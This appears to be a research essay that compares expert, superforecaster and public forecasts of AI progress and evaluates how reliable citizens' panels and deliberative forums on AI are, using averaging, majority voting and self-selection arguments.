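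The table gives the median answers that the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports for two questions about time horizons and two others from late 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model reaches 80% on tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
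| Capacity of the world's very large data centres at the end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

The public's median forecasts were close to the experts' on everything except eight-hour tasks, where the public's median was seven years later. So far, only the forecasts for the 2026 horizon can be partly scored. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the medians of the other two groups, with seven months of the year remaining.

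All three groups had expected progress to slow down. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days, and METR says that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year, so the same pace would have given

1.5 × 2^(255/129) ≈ 5.9 hours.

The public's median implied a single doubling in that time. But forecasters had reasonable grounds to guess low. METR doesn't test every model, and by October 6 it had no 80% figure for any model newer than Mythos Preview, so forecasters also had to guess what METR would manage to publish. Early doublings may also have been easier than later ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

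The half-hour difference between the public and the experts is too small to show whose judgment was better. Metavert's interval for Mythos Preview, 1.6 to 6.7 hours, contains all three medians. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) also cautions that it doesn't estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one, because both come from the same simple curve.

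METR also changed the tasks in November, adding some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where judgment mattered. For example, METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anyone scoring the 2026 forecasts has to decide whether results on the new tasks count.

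Measures based on real work give very different answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon for such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He says that extrapolating METR's scale gives 33 times the OpenAI figure, or nearly nine hours. A member of the public who had watched AI fail at the office and answered "twenty minutes" would have been close to Naam's estimate for OpenAI, though far too low by METR's measure.

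### Experts have missed too

In an earlier tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, spent four months predicting catastrophic risks and related events. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says the participants deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for both accurate predictions and persuasive reasons. On the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did substantially better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

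This counts against treating lay and expert forecasts as interchangeable. But the questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The public group lacked expertise and had not taken part in the tournament's four months of debate, so we can't tell from the result how much of the gap deliberation would have closed.

Both of the better groups underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score,

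(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84, so a person who knew nothing and said 50% would have beaten them easily. One question is a poor test, though. If somebody gives 2.3% to fifty unlikely events and one of them happens, the forecasts were about right.

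Experts also underestimated how well models would do on a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and it had found the same for three older benchmarks. A reader commented under its report that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were off by only about three problems.

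Some specialists have instead overestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a 2025 forecasting survey. Some of the survey's best-known participants overestimated progress on tests of software engineering and AI research. Models improved faster on a cybersecurity test than the combined forecast predicted, but public attention to AI grew more slowly than predicted.

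Experts can also lack information. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team was surprised to find inside Anthropic in 2026 that progress had become about twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An outside speaker couldn't have passed that evidence on to a citizens' panel.

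### Groups working on problems with known answers

The surveys compare people who differ in knowledge, but they can't isolate the effect of discussion. Experiments can, and the gains are largest where a right answer is easy to recognise. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave 143 students a logic puzzle called the selection task. In its usual form, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people pick E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. Once somebody explains the 7, the others can check the reasoning, much as the two lawyers in the hospital example would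 accept Mina's plain-language draft.

Groups can even beat their best member at such problems. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) had 760 students crack a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits, with feedback after each attempt. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

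Estimates are harder because nobody in the group can prove the answer. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then revised their individual answers. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. Even the average from only four groups, 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of thousands of first individual answers.

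Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) got a less encouraging result in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. Their 144 students saw one another's estimates but did not discuss them. The estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate overall. Navajas's groups may have done better because they exchanged reasons, though the two experiments also differed in their questions and in how people were grouped. Growing agreement in a citizens' panel is therefore not enough to show that its judgments are becoming more accurate.

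Researchers disagree more about whether a group needs diverse members or able ones. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. This was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence, and more strongly related to how well members read emotions and how evenly they shared the talking. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) failed to confirm this in *Smart Groups of Smart People*. In their three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no detectable difference.

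The experiment most directly relevant to policy questions supports choosing people for ability. In a two-year tournament on world politics, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without brief training in probability. They report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that teamwork and training both improved accuracy. After the first year they also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which improved accuracy further. If choosing top scorers always lost a group more in variety than it gained in skill, these teams should have done worse. The result fits the simulations in which success on one problem carries over to the next, where top scorers could also win. The elite forecasters may also have worked harder once they had been singled out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the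 effect of ability. Still, it gives little reason to expect a random group to out-predict good forecasters.

### How much applies to a weekend on AI?

The puzzle results carry over best to flaws that anyone can see once somebody points them out. If one of the 40 Swiss members had said that a person can sign a chatbot's poem, the others would probably have seen the flaw in their label at once, just as the students understood the 7. Members would find it much harder to tell during a discussion who is right about how many jobs AI will eliminate, and disagreements about values have no right answer.

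Feedback is another difference. Laughlin's students learned after every attempt whether they were right, and the tournament forecasters could see how their predictions had turned out. Panel members go home before anybody has tried their proposals, and they may leave much more confident, as the Belgians did, without knowing whether their confidence is justified.

Panel members may have a stake in the answer, which could make their answers worse. A member who wants a tax on job losses has a reason to predict large losses, especially if a minister is going to read the report. Nobody in Navajas's audience had a reason to prefer a particular answer about the height of the Eiffel Tower. On the other hand, the subject matters more to panel members, and they have days instead of minutes to think about it.

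The expert briefing may be the most important difference. The groups of five had only what each person remembered, so discussion could bring together different pieces of knowledge. Panel members have all heard the same speakers, so combining their answers will not remove a speaker's error. A briefing can still help where the public is less accurate than the experts. An hour on the trend in time horizons would probably have led many people to choose a date earlier than 2037 for eight-hour tasks. But a panel that trusted the median expert on hard programming problems in late 2025 would have been wrong within weeks.

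### A scored component for a future panel

Organisers could test how well their participants judge by adding about 20 questions with checkable answers. The questions should cover facts and predictions that the recommendations depend on. For a panel on software that screens tenants, they might look like this.

| Question | When the answer is known | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors re-examined 200 refusals. How many were wrong? | Before the panel meets, but sealed until it ends | The auditors |
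| What share of people who read the proposed notice will find the deadline for an appeal? | Within weeks | The organisers, from a trial with the notice |
| Will at least 30% of refused applicants appeal in the first year? | After a year | The housing regulator |

Members would answer privately three times: before the first speaker, after the briefing and after the discussion. At a minute per question, that takes an hour in total. Each small group would then agree on a joint answer. Comparable people outside the panel would answer on the same dates, and half of them would receive the written briefing. If that half improved as much as the members, the reading would explain the members' improvement, rather than the meeting. A few specialists should answer too, preferably some who don't speak at the panel.

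A panel's forecasts could also be compared with a chatbot's at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a benchmark that compares language models' forecasts with those of the public and superforecasters. One reader noted that most leading models beat the public's median when the models could use tools. If a panel's predictions are no better than a chatbot's, its forecasts add little, though it may still have good reasons for its recommendations.

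For yes-or-no questions, the organisers can use the Brier score. Suppose members on average give a 50% chance that at least 30% of applicants will appeal, and raise it to 70% after discussion. The average forecast's score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if that many appeal, and worsens to 0.49 if fewer do. For quantities, the organisers need only measure the distance between the estimate and the true value.

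The number of questions matters more than the number of panel members, because a single surprise affects every member's score. Suppose the gap between the panel's and the specialists' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. To be statistically significant, the average gap would have to be about 0.11 with ten questions and about 0.07 with 20. Twenty questions about one law would provide less evidence than 20 unrelated questions, since the forecasts may all be wrong for the same reason. Several panels could share a core of questions and build up a record together.

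To avoid the trouble with time horizons, each question should name the publication that will supply the answer, the version of any test, the date, and what happens if nobody publishes a figure. Organisers should also avoid questions whose answers depend on later opinion. LEAP, for instance, asked for the probability that most of its panelists will agree that AI matching top professionals exists, which is partly a forecast about the panelists. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers to another question of this type, and the institute revised the report.

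A small prize for accuracy would give members a reason to say what they expect rather than what would help their side. The 2022 tournament also rewarded persuasive reasons, which is riskier on a panel because a good talker can persuade the others at the table of something false. The organisers could instead reward written reasons that made other people's answers more accurate.

They should publish the forecasts next to the recommendations that depend on them. If a panel recommends a right of appeal because it expects 40% of refused applicants to use it, the regulator's figures will show a year later whether that many did.

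## Averaging, majority voting and agreement between exercises

Deliberative polls and Polis votes involve no relay search, and the two panels used it only partly. The results of these exercises may still deserve trust for other reasons. Averaging many guesses can cancel individual errors, a majority can be more reliable than any of its members, and exercises held in different places may reach the same conclusion. These three arguments are older and simpler than the diversity-beats-ability theorem, but each has its own conditions.

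### Averaging

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, whose true value is θ (theta). Person i guesses sᵢ, and the average guess is c. Hong and Page use the following identity, which Romaniega discusses in an appendix:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. This follows from writing each person's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), where sᵢ is the person's guess, c is the group's average and θ is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over everybody. The cross term disappears because the differences between the guesses and their average add up to zero. Romaniega notes that the identity is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

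Suppose the hospital with the scan-reading software wants to know how many of its next 100 patients will ask for a second reading. The true number turns out to be 30.

| | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 100 | 225 |
| Karl | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Mina | 50 | 400 | 225 |
| Average | 35 | 175 | 150 |

The group's squared error is 175 − 150 = 25, so it misses by five patients. Ruth's guess is too low and Mina's too high, and the two errors partly cancel. Since a variance is never negative, the identity guarantees only that a group's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. The group in this example does no better than Karl alone, and a specialist who guessed 31 would beat all of them.

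Errors also fail to cancel when everybody errs in the same direction. If a speaker first tells the three that patients distrust software, and each then guesses 20 higher, the guesses are 40, 55 and 70. The members disagree as much as before, so the variance is still 150, but the average squared error rises to 775 and the group's squared error to 625. The group now misses by 25 patients instead of five.

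Adding people doesn't help against a shared error. If everyone has a shared bias b, and individual errors are otherwise independent with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n.

With a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, the typical error of the average estimate is about 11.1 for ten people and 10.0 for four hundred.

More disagreement does not always make the average more accurate, either. If Mina guesses 95 instead of 50 in the original example, the variance rises from 150 to 1,050, but the group's error grows from five patients to 20. Romaniega criticises Page for saying in a lecture that a large collective error requires small diversity. A large collective error only requires the average squared error to be much larger than the variance, and both change whenever somebody changes a guess.

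The identity applies to few results of the exercises on AI, because the organisers hardly ever asked for an estimate. Participants in Meta's forums gave ratings from 0 to 10, which express what they favoured and have no true value θ to be compared with. Spaniards, for example, gave an average of 8.15 to the use of past conversations if users are notified and can delete them. The Belgian panel did give a figure for jobs, but its members all adopted the International Monetary Fund's, so the variance is zero and the average has the same error as the Fund's figure.

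### Majority voting

The Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, concerns votes between two options of which one is right. It assumes that each voter picks the right option with the same probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

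where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, the majority becomes ever more likely to be wrong.

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 41 | 74% | 26% |
| 393 | 98% | 2% |

Large groups thus amplify whatever competence their members have. At the end of Meta's 2023 forum, 37.3% of the 393 Americans chose the right description of how chatbots work. If 393 people voted on a yes-or-no question, each with a 0.373 probability of being right, we would expect about 147 right answers, and a majority needs 197. The standard deviation is √(393 × 0.373 × 0.627) ≈ 9.6, so the gap of 50 votes is more than five standard deviations. The chance of a correct majority is less than one in a million.

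This calculation underestimates the participants. The 62.7% who did not choose the right description include people who answered "don't know", and Chang and colleagues don't separate them from those who chose a wrong description. Whether people who don't know abstain or toss a coin, right votes outnumber wrong ones on average if more than 25.4% of all participants answered "don't know". If 30% abstained, for example, about 147 people would vote for the right answer and 129 for the wrong one, and the right answer would win about 86% of the time.

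The forum's question also had more than two possible answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the jury theorem to such questions in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). With several options, each voter only needs to be more likely to choose the right option than any other single option. The option with the most votes then becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, even if p is well below one half. If there were four descriptions and the wrong answers split evenly, about 82 of the 393 participants would choose each wrong one, far fewer than the 147 who chose the right one.

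Wrong answers often don't split evenly, though. If 45% of participants believed that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, that description would get more votes than the right one about 95% of the time. We would need the number of people who chose each answer to know which case applies, and even reassuring numbers would cover only this one fact.

Independence is the harder condition for a deliberation to meet, because everybody hears the same speakers. Suppose 393 voters would each be right 55% of the time on their own. They all hear a briefing that is right 70% of the time, and each voter follows it with probability 0.3 and otherwise judges alone. On average, 68.5% of votes are right when the briefing is right, and 38.5% when it is wrong. The majority therefore nearly always sides with the briefing and is right about 70% of the time, compared with 98% if nobody had heard it. If just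 one voter in eleven follows a mistaken briefing, the majority is no better than a coin toss.

Informing voters can still make the majority more accurate. If a good briefing raised each voter's chance of being right from 45% to 60%, the majority would go from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. Whether deliberation helps depends on how much it raises competence and how many errors it makes people share. The exercises on AI measured gains in competence only roughly, through knowledge questions, and did not measure shared errors.

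A large majority doesn't show whether p is above 0.5 either. If 85% of participants vote the same way and the theorem's assumptions hold, p is probably close to 0.85 or 0.15, but the vote count is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires scoring voters on similar questions with known answers, as the test questions in the previous section would do.

### Do the exercises recommend the same things?

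If panels and polls with different participants arrive at the same recommendation, they may all have noticed something true. Some recommendations do recur.

| Topic | Belgian panel | Swiss assembly | Meta's 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Label images made with AI, and make media and political parties say when they use it | Label works made by humans | Tell users if a chatbot uses past conversations, and tell other people if it helps someone with a relationship |
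| Human control | Involve a person throughout high-risk decisions | Limit the power of AI to decide by itself | Let users choose how predictable a chatbot is |
| Education | Put AI into school curricula, and hold campaigns in places such as community centres and retirement homes | Offer courses from childhood on, and create pools of experts | No proposal on the subject |

The agreement is strongest on general aims. Everybody wants people to know when they are dealing with AI, but one panel would label AI images and another would label human works. Labelling AI images makes unlabelled pictures look genuine, so a forger need only leave the label off. If human works carry the label instead, anything without one becomes suspect, including the work of an amateur who never applied. A government could not follow both panels without running two systems.

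The term "human control" is used even more broadly. The Belgians were thinking of a doctor or a loan officer, while the forum's participants were choosing a setting on a product. The forum's organisers did not ask about education, so the lack of a view on it does not count as disagreement.

Summaries can also make results look more alike than they are. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the Swiss proposals as centred on privacy protection, transparency and meaningful human control. But in the final list, data protection appears only in the title of one issue and in a proposal for awareness courses. No proposal requires a human to make or approve decisions. The demand to limit what AI can decide by itself is in the preamble, which the organisers drew from members' spontaneous remarks on the last day.

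The more likely exercises are to endorse a bad recommendation, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a recommendation is good. Suppose each exercise endorses 80% of good recommendations and 40% of bad ones. One endorsement then doubles the odds that a recommendation is good, and two independent endorsements quadruple them, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. If each exercise instead endorses 95% of good recommendations and 90% of bad ones, two independent endorsements raise a 50% probability only to 53%. "Teach people about AI" is probably closer to the second case, because hardly anybody would vote against it.

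Some of these conclusions need little deliberation. The EPFL AI Center reports that 90% of the 734 respondents to the Swiss survey agreed, before the assembly met, that an AI system should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, and 2% disagreed. This is good evidence that people want disclosure, but it also means that an exercise favouring disclosure adds nothing to what a questionnaire would have found.

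Agreement on more specific ideas is more informative, because a panel could easily have left them out. Both panels wanted AI to remain optional. The Belgians wrote that schools should neither ban it nor make it compulsory, and the Swiss wrote that everyone should be free not to use it. Both also proposed making those who profit from AI pay for some of its effects on work, though the Belgians considered a tax on profits from AI and the Swiss a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses.

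### More favourable after deliberating

Participants' opinion of AI also improved in every exercise where organisers asked about it.

| Exercise | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | I trust AI (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgium | The development of AI worries me (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgium | AI threatens employment (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Forum 2023, Brazil | AI has a positive impact | 77.6% | 81.7% |
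| Forum 2023, Germany | AI has a positive impact | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Forum 2023, Spain | AI has a positive impact | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Forum 2023, United States | AI has a positive impact | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The EPFL AI Center reports a statistically significant change in the same direction among the Swiss members, without giving its size.

One explanation is that people learned something. Many had never used a chatbot, and someone who knows AI mostly from alarming headlines may become calmer after seeing a program read an X-ray. Spain's results in the 2023 forum fit this explanation well. Spanish participants had the largest rise in favourable opinions, 8.8 percentage points, but they also became more aware of problems, which simple promotion of the technology would hardly have achieved. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by 11.3 points, and agreement that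 they raise privacy concerns rose by 7.4.

But framing (the way organisers present a subject) explains other changes better. Agreement that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose from 43.6% to 54.2% in Spain and from 31.3% to 38.9% in Germany. Researchers would need to follow users over months to learn whether chatbots relieve loneliness, and a weekend of conversation can't settle it. Participants probably changed their minds because they had heard a persuasive argument or enjoyed trying a chatbot.

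The panels' programmes would probably have raised trust in AI even if AI deserved no more trust than before. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union opened its panel with demonstrations, which seldom show a system failing. The change of speakers that observers reported in Brussels may also have raised trust, as may Marcel Salathé's role in Lausanne as both organiser and main speaker.

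The Belgian figure on employment is particularly hard to interpret. By the end, members firmly rejected the statement that AI threatens employment, with an average of 1.5 out of 5. Yet in their first message they warned of unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions. They may have expected retraining to make up for the losses, or they may have answered the questionnaire in the good mood of a last afternoon. Either way, the message is a better guide than the score to what the panel thought about work.

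Neither panel reports a control group, although both could have drawn one from the volunteers who did not end up on the panel, more than a thousand in Belgium and 137 in Switzerland. The organisers could easily have emailed them the same questionnaire at the same two times.

Meta's forum had a control group, but the published comparison covers the proposals and leaves out the question about AI's positive impact. The rises of 4.1 to 8.8 points on that question are therefore not corrected for changes among the controls, which can be as large as those among participants. In Brazil, for example, participants' support for letting chatbots respond to a user's emotional cues, if the user is informed, rose by about half a point on the scale from 0 to 10. Support among the controls rose by 0.49, so deliberation explains almost none of the change.

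In the corrected results on the proposals, taking part made Spaniards more willing to accept humanlike chatbots when users are informed, by 0.70 points, and made Brazilians less willing to accept them when users are not informed, by 0.52 points. This doesn't suggest a general drift towards approval, because support should have risen in both cases if the briefing had simply persuaded participants to favour AI. Learning, or at least more careful thought, probably explains a good part of these changes. Framing can more easily influence answers to the general question about AI's impact, because that question includes no condition or drawback for participants to weigh.

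A control group that only answers surveys still can't separate the effects of learning from those of framing, since it receives neither the facts nor the framing that participants do. To separate the two, organisers would have to split participants at random and give each half a briefing by a different organisation, perhaps a university and a consumer group. Changes that appeared in both halves would be more likely to come from the facts the briefings shared.

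### Shared speakers, organisers and news

Agreement between exercises is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. The deliberative polls' errors are not fully independent, because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run all of the polls. If the format or the software shifts opinions in some direction, it probably does so in every poll.

The formula that reduced the 52 Coloradans to about 36 independent people also applies to whole exercises. If the errors of four exercises correlate at 0.5, the four carry about as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent exercises. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forums, but it is unlikely to be zero.

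A common organiser doesn't force participants to agree, however. In the 2023 forum, participants rated whether chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local views. Support fell from 70.0% to 62.4% in Brazil and rose from 47.1% to 55.1% in Spain, although both samples had worked through the same proposals in the same format. Both changes remained significant after correction for the control groups. A result that appears in all four countries, like the rejection of unannounced use of past conversations, is therefore stronger evidence than a result from one country, though weaker than the same result from four separate studies.

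The Belgian and Swiss panels had different organisers and met more than a year apart, so they are more independent. But both drew many of their speakers from universities, and both asked for more public money for AI research, which would benefit universities. A third panel with the same kind of speakers would add little evidence.

Even when exercises have different organisers and speakers, their participants are exposed to the same news. In the Swiss survey, 77% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about deepfakes and disinformation before any assembly had met. The Belgian panel devoted one of its nine messages to the same worry. Participants in both countries had been reading about forged videos for years. They may all be right to worry, but their agreement adds little evidence beyond the reporting they had read.

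### When the question is what people want

The arguments from accuracy don't apply in their usual form to questions of values. In Meta's forum, most Brazilian participants accepted chatbots that use people's online activity and most German participants did not, and neither majority was mistaken. But a sample can still misrepresent what the whole population would want if it had heard the same information and arguments. Its members may differ from everybody else, or the briefing may steer them. Chance can also cause error, but this error shrinks as the sample grows.

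Self-selection acts like the shared bias in the averaging example. Let r be the share of the population who would volunteer, V the share of volunteers who would support a proposal after deliberating, and N the same share among everybody else. Even a perfect random draw from the volunteers then misses the population's informed opinion by

(1 − r)(V − N).

For the Swiss assembly, r was about 0.025. If 80% of such volunteers would support a proposal but only 60% of other people would, the assembly would on average overstate support by 19.5 percentage points, whether it had 40 members or 4,000. When r is this small, the error is almost as large as the difference between volunteers and others.

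Quotas and weights remove the part of this difference that goes with age, sex or education, but not the part that comes from an interest in AI. Before the 2023 forum, about 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar. Support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher among American users than among non-users. The American weights covered gender, age, education and race, but not chatbot use. If only 30% of all American adults had used a chatbot at the time, a gap of 25 points would mean that the forum overstated support for this freedom by about seven points.

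The best check compares opinions as well as demographics. Before drawing the assembly, the EPFL AI Center asked all 734 respondents how they felt about AI, and 37% were positive, 30% neutral and 31% negative. It could publish the same three figures for the volunteers and for the 40 members. It has done this for political position, where the median was 5 on a 0 to 10 scale in every group, but someone in the political centre may be enthusiastic or frightened about AI. Comparing feelings about AI would still leave out the 90% of invited people who never answered the questionnaire.

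The problem also arises outside AI. In *Democracy in Practice*, Lukensmeyer examines three participatory projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado. She finds that Americans are willing to take part and to accept the outcomes. She also concludes that representativeness is essential and hard to achieve.

How much self-selection matters depends on the size of the majority. The forum's majorities for a right to delete past conversations are so large that correcting for a good deal of self-selection would still leave a majority. But only 51% of American participants would let chatbots be offensive if users are informed, so a slight tilt in the sample could have decided that result.

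Organisers could estimate how much self-selection skews the results by offering a random tenth of the people they invite three times the usual fee, which should attract some who would otherwise have declined. If participants offered the higher fee held much the same opinions after deliberating as the rest, it would be safer to assume that the people who still refused would have held similar opinions.
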